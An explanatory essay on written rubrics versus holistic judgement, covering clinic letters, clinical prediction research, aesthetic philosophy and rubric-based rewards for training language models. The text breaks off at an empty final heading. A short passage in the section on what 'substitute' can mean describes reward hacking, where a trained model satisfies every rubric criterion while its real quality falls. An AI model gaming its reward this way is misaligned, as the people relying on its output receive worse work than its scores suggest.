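# Written criteria and direct judgement in evaluating the quality of work

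## Two ways to score the quality of a piece of work

Teachers mark essays, agencies assess translations, senior lawyers review junior lawyers' drafts, and companies that build language models grade their models' answers. Such work rarely comes with an answer key, so an evaluator has to decide how good it is. One method is direct judgement, in which the evaluator reads the piece and judges it as a whole. Alternatively, someone can write down beforehand what a good piece should have or lack, and the evaluator then checks the piece against each item and combines the results. Each item is a criterion, and the whole list, usually with weights and a rule for combining the scores, is a rubric.

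Educators have long disputed how written criteria and direct judgement relate. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019), a study of exam marking at a British university, reports that the literature mostly treats them as opposites and has reached no clear conclusion. Some people think a good enough rubric can replace direct judgement. Others think experienced evaluators perceive quality, and that criteria are only an incomplete description of what they perceive. Many practitioners use both. The dispute has since spread to AI, where developers train language models on rubric scores and on preferences between outputs, often using another language model (an LLM judge) to do the scoring.

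### A worked example

Suppose a clinic needs a short letter explaining a blood test result to a patient, and receives two drafts, A and B. The clinic's rubric has three criteria: the letter states the result correctly (weight 5), tells the patient what to do next (weight 3) and stays under 200 words (weight 2). Letter A meets all three. Letter B meets only the first two, because it is 230 words long. When the clinic shows both letters to ten evaluators without the rubric and asks which is better, seven choose B.

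The usual formula for a rubric score is the one that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use to train language models:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not. Letter A scores (5 + 3 + 2)/10 = 1.0 and letter B scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between tasks whose rubrics differ in length.

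The formula also lets criteria compensate for one another. A short letter with clear instructions and the wrong test result scores 0.5, and so does a long letter with the right result and no instructions. The clinic would presumably reject the letter with the wrong result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness in the training of language models and considers grouping criteria so that none in the group counts unless all are met. Formulas also differ in how they handle penalties. Suppose the clinic adds a fault of weight 2 for naming a drug that the doctor did not prescribe. In the formula that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives, a fault subtracts from the total, and a blank page scores 2/10 = 0.2 because it is within the word limit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for every fault avoided and divides by the sum of all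 the weights, including those of faults, which raises the blank page's score to 4/12, or 0.33.

The evaluators' choices call for a different formula, the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it for chess in 1928, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$, and the probability that an evaluator prefers $i$ to $j$ is

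$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = \ln \pi_i - \ln \pi_j .$$

The right-hand form turns odds into a distance on a scale. A vote of seven to three gives odds of 7/3, so letter B leads letter A by ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

That number has no fixed zero, so scores of 0 and 0.85 fit the votes exactly as well as scores of 5 and 5.85. The votes also don't show whether either letter is fit to send. The lead of 0.85 can't be compared with the rubric gap of 0.2 because the units differ. The model also assumes that a single scale can represent the panel's preferences. If evaluators preferred A to some third letter C by two to one, the odds would multiply, and B should beat C by 14 to 3, or 82% of the time. No single scale can represent a panel that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Ten evaluators are also a small sample.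 Ten coin tosses produce seven or more heads about 17% of the time, so the example has to assume that the 70% share would hold up in a larger panel.

On that assumption, the rubric scores conflict with the evaluators' judgement, and adjusting the weights cannot resolve the conflict. Letter A meets every criterion that B meets and one more, so A scores higher under any positive weights. Either the rubric lacks a criterion for something the evaluators noticed, such as a kinder tone or a plainer explanation of what the result means, or the evaluators responded to something that should not count, such as B's greater length.

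### Whole or parts, alone or compared

The clinic's two procedures differ in two respects. The rubric breaks a letter into parts and scores each letter by itself. The evaluators judged whole letters, and judged them against each other. Nothing forces these choices to go together, and separating them gives four procedures:

| | One work alone | Two works compared |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged as a whole** | Overall rating: "How good is letter B, from 1 to 10?" | Pairwise preference: "Which letter is better?" |
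| **Judged by parts** | Rubric score: "Does letter B tell the patient what to do next?", and so on for each criterion | Criterion-by-criterion comparison: "Which letter tells the patient more clearly what to do next?", and so on |

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three formats for LLM judges: overall rating, pairwise preference and rubric scoring. A less familiar format compares two pieces of work criterion by criterion. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, raters committed to an overall preference between two recordings before comparing them on six separate qualities. This order was meant to keep the details from influencing the overall preference. Schools use a related method called comparative judgement, which builds a scale of quality from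 many pairwise comparisons by several judges. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) describes a version in which judges compare pupils' work on each learning outcome, and a weighted combination of the results gives the final ranking.

The boundaries between the rows of the table are gradual. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* places marking practices on a continuum. Near one end, the marker scores each criterion and applies an explicit rule. Further along, the marker keeps all the criteria in mind and combines them by an unstated rule. Gunjal and colleagues have an LLM judge do much the same when they show it the rubric and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10.

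Studies that compare "rubrics" with "preferences" usually compare the bottom left of the table with the top right, so they change both things at once. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with practising lawyers. If preferences do better in such a study, it may be because an overall judgement takes in qualities that the criteria omit, or equally because people find it easier to compare two pieces of work than to score one alone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

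A few experiments change one thing at a time. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, asked one model to predict which of two programs people had preferred, across 3,785 cases. The model was right 60.4% of the time when it chose between whole programs, 55.0% when it scored each program alone on generated criteria, and 61.8% when it compared the programs criterion by criterion. The loss therefore seems to come from scoring each program alone rather than from using criteria. However, the comparing version also replaced the weighted sum with a model that weighed up the separate verdicts, and the target was itself a set of pairwise choices, which suits a method that compares.

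Other studies have also found advantages in comparison. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts both rated and compared the same paintings on the same dimensions, and comparison improved on numerical scoring most on subjective dimensions such as artistic conception. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used the same rubric in two ways to train a small model to write stories. The trained model beat its untrained version in 57.5% of comparisons when it was rewarded for its rubric score, and in 69.6% when it was rewarded for winning comparisons on the rubric. The advantage nearly disappeared on medical questions, where comparison produced an improvement of 14.6% and scoring 13.4% in versions that introduced the criteria one at a time. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to the medical criteria being easier to verify, which seems plausible,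 since a judge hardly needs a second answer to check whether the first lists a drug's side effects.

Comparison can also magnify irrelevant differences. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one speech judge barely changed its scores when the experimenters added a second of silence to each end of a recording, but in direct comparison its preference for the padded version fell to 0.069. Other judges gave mixed results, so the effect is not general.

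Gunjal and colleagues had LLM judges score each answer separately and varied only whether the judges saw a rubric. With a rubric, judges of every size more often gave the better of two medical answers the higher rating, and small judges improved most. Part of the improvement came from the rubrics' content, since a stronger model had written them from reference answers. Rubrics written without reference answers still helped, but less.

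### From judgement to reward

Developers can turn each of the four procedures into a reward, the number that a training algorithm uses to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. In the method these studies use, the model writes several responses to one prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), each response gets a reward, and the algorithm favours those above the group's average. An overall rating from 1 to 10 becomes a reward once rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a rubric score can be used unchanged. To use pairwise preferences, developers first collect many pairs in which people have marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. They then fit a reward model, which assigns a single number $r$ to any response, by minimising $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning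 from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this expression from the Bradley–Terry model. Although people label by comparing responses, the reward model scores each response alone. For criterion-by-criterion comparison, Motwani and colleagues use win rates. In a group of eight, a response that the judge prefers to five of the other seven on some criterion earns 5/7 for it, and a weighted average over the criteria gives the reward. The choice of procedure can change which kind of response the model learns to write. For the clinic's letters, rubric rewards of 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B put A above the average of 0.9 and push the model towards letters like A, whereas preference rewards of 0 for A and 0.85 for B push it towards letters like B.

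### What "substitute" can mean

The claim that a rubric can substitute for direct judgement can mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

Substitution may mean that the rubric gives the same ranking as direct judgement would. The clinic's rubric fails in this sense because it reverses the order of the two letters. Li and colleagues' accuracy figures measure this kind of substitution, with people's choices as the standard. A rubric can at best match the evaluators on such a test, because any disagreement with them counts as an error, even where they were wrong.

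A bolder claim is that the rubric's ranking is better than the evaluators'. Perhaps the seven evaluators liked B only because it looked more thorough, and A, which the rubric ranked first, is the better piece of work. Anyone who argues this needs a standard of quality other than the evaluators' preferences.

The claim may instead be that the rubric works as a training target. This differs from the claim that it ranks well, because a ranking test uses existing outputs, while training produces new ones and selects them for scoring well. A rubric could rank existing letters sensibly and still, after long training, yield curt letters that satisfy every criterion but that no patient would want to receive. That would be reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stagnates or falls. Conversely, a crude rubric that is bad at ranking good letters may still improve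 a weak model if that model often omits the test result.

### Testing a method without a neutral standard

Researchers cannot find out which method ranks work better by checking both against the true quality of the work. Yang and colleagues explain that a rubric and a panel's preferences each amount to a definition of quality, so neither can be used to judge which method is better. Researchers have three ways around this problem.

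Measured agreement between judges is evidence of reliability, meaning that repeated judgements or different judges give similar results, but it is weak evidence of validity, meaning that the score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Ten clerks counting the words in a letter will all agree on whether it is under 200 words, but they will learn almost nothing about whether the letter is good. Evaluators who give overall verdicts can also agree because they all respond to the same superficial feature.

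Another way is to check against an outside outcome. Researchers in mathematics education have correlated comparative judgements with ordinary examination marks. Pombal and colleagues used instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas, and tests that computer code either passes or fails. They had no such check for medical conversations, so they used the majority vote of five models as the reference, which again measures agreement. Outcomes in professional work also depend on much besides quality. A strong legal brief can lose on bad facts, as Yang and colleagues point out, and the clinic's patient may miss the next appointment even if the letter is good.

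The remaining option is to produce work that deliberately differs in quality. Gunjal and colleagues altered copies of medical answers that practitioners had approved, so they knew in advance which of each pair should be rated higher. Yang and colleagues had a model write legal work at three intended levels of quality. This approach avoids defining quality by either of the methods under test, but the result depends on what the experimenter chooses to vary. For example, letter A's rubric score falls from 1.0 to 0.7 if the experimenter deletes the instructions to the patient, but stays at 1.0 if the experimenter makes the tone cold.

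## The case that written criteria can replace direct judgement

The strongest argument for replacing direct judgement with written criteria starts from psychologists' research on prediction. This research has an outside standard that comparisons of rubrics with direct judgement usually lack, because psychologists can record which patients an expert and a formula each predict will relapse, or which applicants will get good grades, and later check the predictions against what happened. In about a century of such studies, formulas have nearly always equalled or beaten the experts.

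### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using the same information about a person, such as test scores and life history, to predict one of a few possible outcomes. A clinician weighs the information informally, while a formula combines it by a fixed rule. In each of the roughly 20 studies Meehl found, the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

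The earliest of them used something very like a rubric, as *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts that seemed to bear on whether a prisoner would reoffend after parole, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. Burgess scored each fact 0 or 1 and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 reoffended.

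Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists called a man unlikely to violate parole, one was right 85% of the time and the other 80%. When they called a man likely to violate it, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, respectively. Burgess's count, with a cut-off of ten points, was right 86% and 51% of the time, about as often as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. It also gave an answer for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could put difficult cases down as uncertain.

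*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons of formulas with clinicians from research on health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in under 6%, according to Recht. He also cites a later meta-analysis of 48 predictions, in which 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% showed similar accuracy and 10% favoured clinicians. The average advantage is modest, and many studies found little or none, so the record is impressive mainly because clinicians were so rarely more accurate.

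### Why a formula can beat the person it copies

A formula can take its weights from past outcomes, but people who evaluate essays or letters seldom have outcome data. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested a method that doesn't need it. Using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, 29 clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each of 861 psychiatric patients seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings, then used those weights to rate the patients again. Although the formulas were derived only from the psychologists' own ratings, 25 of the 29 (86%) matched the patients' actual diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on.

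The explanation is that people's judgements vary for reasons unrelated to the case in front of them. Goldberg mentions boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction. Suppose an evaluator at the clinic scores four letters out of 10 for accuracy and for clarity, and means her overall mark to be the average of the two. In practice each overall mark comes out a point too high or too low. She marks the same four letters on two different days:

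| Letter | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall mark, Monday | Overall mark, Thursday | Average of accuracy and clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Q | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| R | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| S | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

On Monday she ranks Q above P and S above R, and on Thursday she ranks R above Q. A regression on all eight overall marks gives accuracy and clarity a weight of one half each, because her two errors on every letter cancel out. The formula recovers the rule she meant to follow, and anyone who uses it will rank the letters in the order P, Q, R, S every time.

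How much accuracy the errors cost depends on their size. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one. If her errors are unrelated to the letters' true quality, then

$$r_{\text{evaluator}} = r_{\text{formula}} \times \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{formula}}}{V_{\text{formula}} + V_{\text{error}}}}$$

where each $r$ is a correlation with true quality and each $V$ is a variance. The formula's marks in the table have a variance of 1.25 and the errors have a variance of 1, so the square root is about 0.75. If the formula's marks correlated 0.60 with quality, hers would correlate only 0.45.

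The calculation assumes that everything the formula discards is error. A good evaluator may also notice things that no weighted sum can represent, for example that a blunt sentence does harm only when the test result is bad. Goldberg used an equation that includes both effects:

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e .$$

$R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum of the scores reproduces the judge's ratings, $R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome, and $G$ is the correlation between those two sums. $C$ is the correlation between the two sums' errors, so it reflects any useful insight in the ratings that the formula leaves out.

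For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08. The formula's correlation with the diagnoses is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying by 0.77 reduces this to 0.24, and the second term adds about 0.05. The total is 0.29 on these rounded figures, and Goldberg reports 0.28. The psychologists perceived something that their formulas missed, but this raised the correlation by less than their inconsistency lowered it.

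In a harder test, Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the patients and compared it with the psychologist on the rest, and 72% of the formulas still did better. However, the average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, which beat both the typical formula and a formula fitted to the averages (0.33). Averaging over many people removes random error too. Goldberg's result therefore counts against relying on one evaluator more than against direct judgement as such, although a panel takes more work because every member has to judge every case.

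### Choosing the criteria and the weights

People who write rubrics usually have to guess the weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives reasons to think that this matters less than one would expect. He compared the average judge in five studies with several formulas that used the same information. One copied the judge's weights, as Goldberg's did. Another gave every item equal weight, and a third used weights drawn at random, with only the direction of each item fixed in advance. The numbers below are correlations with the outcome:

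| What the judges predicted | Judge | Copy of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
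| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

In the fourth study, Dawes compared a university admissions committee's ratings with an equal-weight sum of an aptitude test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the applicant's previous college. The sum predicted the faculty's later ratings of the students far better than the committee did. However, the committee's correlation of 0.19 was calculated from only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale changed slightly from year to year.

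Equal weights work well partly because different weightings of the same items tend to produce similar rankings. Even if $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ correlate 0.80. Fitted weights also pick up accidents of the sample, and Dawes says they need 15 or 20 cases per item before they do better than equal weights. Fitted weights were clearly better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 scores.

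The column of random weights changes the interpretation of Goldberg's result. If random weights do about as well as weights copied from experts, then the copied weights worked because the experts knew which items matter and in which direction, not because the weights captured a subtle policy. Dawes quotes his own earlier conclusion that the trick is "to know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

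A study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes describes, separates the skill of recording relevant features from the skill of combining them into an overall judgement. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, and the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. The features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival when Einhorn combined them by regression.

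Gunjal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a model to answer medical questions. Removing the weights from their rubrics barely changed the trained model's score on a medical benchmark (0.376 without weights, 0.372 with them). Replacing the criteria written for each question with generic ones lowered the score to 0.290. The comparison is only approximate because in this test an LLM judge read the criteria and gave one overall rating instead of adding up points.

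### Audit, dispute and delegation

Written criteria also have advantages that don't depend on accuracy. A rejected applicant can see that she lost points for her grades and object if someone copied them down wrongly, but she can't check an overall impression. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a points system to divide cuts in fellowships between departments. He was told "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system, after realising it couldn't defend cuts based on intuition.

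Criteria can also show people what they disagree about. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which civil liberties and minority groups opposed as needlessly destructive. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, which produced three criteria: stopping an attacker from firing back, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight them, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. The case doesn't show that the method chose the best bullet, because no one had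 an outcome to check the choice against, but it does show that people who disagree about which option is best can sometimes agree on the criteria for choosing.

Dawes also argues from fairness. A committee that admits a low-scoring applicant for a special talent has to reject someone with a higher score, who may have an equal talent that nobody looked for.

Delegating evaluation may matter most to companies that build language models. A doctor can't read a million medical answers, but can write down what a good answer must contain, so that less expert people or machines can check the answers. Gunjal and colleagues wanted each criterion to be clear enough for someone without medical knowledge to apply. A language model, rather than an expert, wrote the 7 to 20 criteria for each question.

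*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, brings several of these arguments together. It defines a rubric by four properties: people can read its criteria, the relations between the criteria are stated, each criterion covers a separate part of quality, and different evaluators can check each one independently and get the same answer. According to the survey, neither a single reward score nor unstructured human feedback has these properties, and the overall rating is a precursor of the rubric. Though favourable to rubrics, the survey doesn't claim that any list of criteria will do, and it cites research in which fixed rubrics struggled to approximate complex reward functions.

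### From predicting outcomes to judging quality

The argument now has to move from predicting relapse and grades to judging the quality of a piece of work. The National Institutes of Health, the US agency for medical research, refused to replace overall ratings of research proposals with separate ratings of their parts because no study had compared the two methods on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) reports two studies designed to make that comparison. Presentations are much closer than parole to the work that rubrics usually score, but they have no later outcome that would show how good they were, as a relapse shows whether a prognosis was right.

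Recht thinks Meehl's result comes mostly from scoring predictions by their average success, because a good statistical rule is then very hard to beat. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them stay out of trouble after release. A common score for forecasts is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 for everyone scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and no other single number scores lower. A clinician who gives half the prisoners 0.9 and the other half 0.5 scores 0.25, unless the two halves succeed at different rates. The best forecast from the record alone is therefore the success rate among people with the same record, which is a statistic.

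Nobody can calculate such a rate for the clinic's letters, because nobody has a set of old letters whose true quality is known. Meehl limited his claim to questions with a few possible answers, and considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones.

Defenders can reply that evaluators lack outcome data too. A teacher who never finds out whether her marks were right has no feedback to improve from. Goldberg intended his method for situations without outcome data, and used a case with known diagnoses only to test it. Dawes makes the same point about choosing graduate students for their eventual professional fulfilment, which nobody can measure for 20 years. We still have a fair idea which qualities favour it, and adding up scores for those qualities at least avoids the inconsistency of making a fresh overall judgement each time. This reply seems right about random error, since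 an evaluator's bad mood distorts her marks whether or not anyone can measure the distortion.

A harder problem is that the prediction studies generally gave the person and the formula the same information. Goldberg's psychologists saw 11 numbers and never met the patients. Someone judging a letter has the whole letter, while the formula has only the scores on the listed criteria. The study of Hodgkin's disease is a partial exception, since the doctors looked at the biopsies themselves and their overall ratings still failed to predict survival. But Einhorn fitted his formula's weights to the survival times, which a rubric writer can't do, and the doctors were rating severity, not trying to predict survival.

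Dawes also states that adding up scores works well when a higher score on each item is better, whatever the other scores are. Test scores and grades roughly meet this condition, but many aspects of quality don't. A joke in a clinic letter, for example, may help when the result is good and offend when it is bad. The clinic could add a criterion such as "the tone suits the result", but an evaluator would then have to judge the tone against the rest of the letter, which looks a lot like direct judgement on a smaller scale.

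The prediction studies also often relied on human judgement. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, include interviewers' ratings among the data that a formula may combine. Dawes says that a formula can't replace the expert in deciding what to look for. Sometimes even the outcome being predicted was a direct judgement. The Oregon study used the faculty's overall rating of each student, given by an average of between five and six members who knew the student's work. The studies therefore show only that a formula can replace the last step, in which one person combines several pieces of information into a verdict. Defenders of written criteria can accept this limit and still claim a good deal, because they think people are weakest at that step.

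Some evidence favours using written criteria to inform an overall judgement rather than scoring each criterion separately. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with rewards from an LLM judge that either checked each criterion for a weighted sum or read all the criteria and gave one overall rating. Models trained with the overall rating scored higher on a medical benchmark, at 0.311 against 0.256 for one set of rubrics and 0.319 against 0.298 for another. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the judge could adjust the balance between criteria to suit each question, which fixed weights can't do.

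The argument from consistency also doesn't help with a criterion that nobody has written down. The effects of an evaluator's moods average out over enough letters, but if the clinic's rubric omits kindness, it will undervalue kind letters every time. Defenders would say that the clinic can add kindness once somebody notices the problem, and that answer works for any quality that evaluators can name.

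## The case that quality is perceived and criteria only describe it

Many philosophers and some education researchers think a competent evaluator perceives how good a particular piece of work is, much as people see that a face is friendly. They deny that evaluators who have named a quality can then write a criterion to replace this perception. On this view, criteria help the evaluator explain the verdict but can't produce it.

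In Robert Pirsig's partly autobiographical novel *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (1974), a writing teacher asks his class to rank four student essays without giving them a definition of quality. He ranks them too, and the class's average ranking is nearly always close to his own. This isn't proof, since the scene is from a novel and real students could agree because they all admire long words. Still, most people have agreed with someone that one essay is better than another without having a definition of a good essay.

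### Taste and rules

This debate is much older than rubrics for marking essays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) describes how a group of literary theorists in the early eighteenth century wanted to give criticism the mathematical rigour that Descartes had given physics. Jean-Baptiste Dubos replied in 1719 that people judge a ragout by tasting it, not by examining the proportions of its ingredients, and that they can tell whether the cook did well even if they don't know the rules of cooking.

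Immanuel Kant took a similar position in 1790. He wrote that if a poem didn't please him and its author defended it by citing the rules of famous critics, he would sooner believe that the rules were false than let them decide his judgement. Avcı (2022) explains in *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments in Critical Theories* that, for Kant, a judgement of taste expresses a pleasure that the judge feels on perceiving the work. Proof that the work follows rules can't give her that pleasure, so it can't give her the judgement either. Kant still thought that beauty was more than a matter of personal liking, since someone who calls a poem beautiful expects everyone else to agree.

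Kant's argument allows plenty of reasoning before the verdict. David Hume had already observed that in the fine arts people often need to draw distinctions, make comparisons and establish facts before they can respond properly to a work. A rubric could guide that preparation. The argument also depends on the premise about pleasure, which fits poems better than clinic letters, because a reader can see that a letter gives the wrong test result whether or not they enjoy reading it.

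If rules can't prove that a work is good, it is puzzling that critics give reasons. The philosopher Julia Peters sets out the usual reconstruction of a critic's argument: this work has a certain quality, works with that quality are to that extent good, and so this work is to that extent good. The American philosopher Arnold Isenberg rejected the general premise in *Critical Communication* (1949). He discussed a critic who praised El Greco's *The Burial of the Count of Orgaz* by pointing out that the outline of the foreground figures rises and falls like a wave. Hardly anyone thinks that wavelike outlines make paintings better, and a bad painter could easily produce them. Isenberg argued that the remark directs the viewer's eye, so that she looks again, follows the line, and is persuaded by what she sees.

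If Isenberg was right, a rubric written before the work exists can at most help an evaluator decide where to look, not how much credit to give for what she finds there.

### Why no list of features is enough

The British philosopher Frank Sibley worked out a related argument in much more detail in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), which distinguishes two kinds of remark about works of art. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a painting uses pale colours or that a play's action takes place in one day. Seeing that the painting is delicate, or that the play is tightly knit, also takes taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things. He accepts that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features, so that a vase may be delicate because of its colour and curves. But he denies that any set of ordinary features guarantees that it is delicate.

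Other concepts have conditions, even if the conditions are loose. Four equal sides and four right angles make a figure square. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but there is an open-ended list of abilities, such as playing chess well, that count towards being intelligent and never against it. Nobody can deny that a person with enough of them is intelligent. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something like fraud or duress defeats it. In all these cases a full enough description settles the question, but it doesn't for "delicate". Slimness, pale colour and gentle curves are as typical of insipid things as of delicate ones, so someone who knows only that a vase has these features still has to look at it to find out whether it is delicate.

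Some features don't point even typically in one direction. Sibley observes that regular metre and rhyme give one poem its power and make another monotonous. As with jokes in the clinic's letters, no fixed weight can represent this. Let $x$ be 1 if a poem's metre is regular and 0 if it isn't, and let $w$ be the weight of that criterion. A positive weight rewards the poem that regular metre spoils, and a negative weight penalises the poem that it strengthens. The rubric's author can repair the formula by adding a second term,

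$$\text{contribution of metre} = wx + vxz ,$$

where $z$ is 1 for poems that suit regular metre and 0 for the others. With $w = -1$ and $v = 2$, regular metre then costs the second sort of poem a point and earns the first sort a point. But someone has to decide the value of $z$ for each new poem. If Sibley is right, no list of ordinary features will do it.

He thinks a richer vocabulary wouldn't help, because even if critics had a name for every shade of blue, the shade that makes one painting delicate could spoil another. He does allow that ordinary features can rule out an aesthetic quality, since a painting made up entirely of pale greys and blues can't be garish. He also allows that thinner glassware is often more delicate. Eaton (1998), in *Aesthetic concepts*, notes that some philosophers go further and reply that aesthetic concepts don't differ essentially from other concepts.

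Sibley also imagines a man without taste who works out rules from careful observation and often says the right thing about a vase. Sibley says this man is guessing, because a slight change in the object could upset his calculations at any time. The example is less damaging to rubrics than it looks, because a clinic that only wants its letters in the right order may not care whether that order comes from perceiving kindness or from applying rules. But the clinic should care about slight changes if the people writing the letters know the rules and have a reason to exploit them.

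This argument is about whether an evaluator can build a judgement from separately described features. It does not establish which way of collecting overall judgements is best, so it gives no reason to prefer comparing two works over rating one alone. The critics Sibley describes do sometimes compare, for example by asking how flat a painting would have been with a lighter yellow, but they also point, repeat themselves, use metaphors and wave their arms, all to get someone to see a quality in the work in front of them.

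### General criteria that still call for taste

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley believed that criticism does have general standards. In *Aesthetics* (1958) he rejected appeals to the artist's intentions and to the critic's own emotions because he thought good reasons must refer to the work. He knew that a merit in one work can be a defect in another, so, as Avcı describes it, he placed specific merits under three general ones: unity, complexity and intensity. For example, a critic may fault a play because its action covers thirty years. That span is a defect only because it makes the play less unified, and disunity counts against any work. Similarly, regular metre could be a merit where it makes a poem more intense and a defect where it doesn't. Beardsley regarded these standards as general tendencies, not universal laws.

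*Relevance and Generality in Aesthetic Evaluation* (1989), a doctoral thesis on Beardsley, accepts that a work's value lies in its capacity to cause aesthetic experience but denies that unity, complexity and intensity are the only features that contribute to it. A longer list would meet that objection, but critics would still need taste to apply it. They would have to see whether this particular play is still unified when its action spans thirty years, and "unified" is the first word on Sibley's own list of aesthetic terms.

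Beardsley and Sibley therefore disagree less than they seem to. Sibley's 1959 argument is about the step from ordinary features to aesthetic qualities, such as from pale colours to delicacy, while Beardsley's standards are about the later step from aesthetic qualities to a verdict, such as from unity to "this is a good play". Sibley separates aesthetic judgements from verdicts in his essay *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic*, reprinted in 2001. In 1959 he said he would also deny that verdicts rest on criteria, but gave no argument. By 1983, in *General Criteria and Reasons in Aesthetics*, he had moved much closer to Beardsley and accepted that qualities such as grace, elegance and wit count in a work's favour in general, although one can do harm in combination with others, as when comic scenes weaken a tragedy. He thought there were many such qualities, whereas Beardsley had only three standards.

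"The letter is kind" can be a good criterion for the clinic, with a positive weight, as long as the person applying it can recognise kindness. "The letter contains the word 'sorry'" is easier to check, but it can't replace the first criterion, because an apology can also sound cold or alarm the patient. Sibley's argument is a serious objection to rubrics that anyone, or any simple program, could apply without judgement, but a much weaker one to rubrics whose criteria need a perceptive reader.

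### Rules for applying rules

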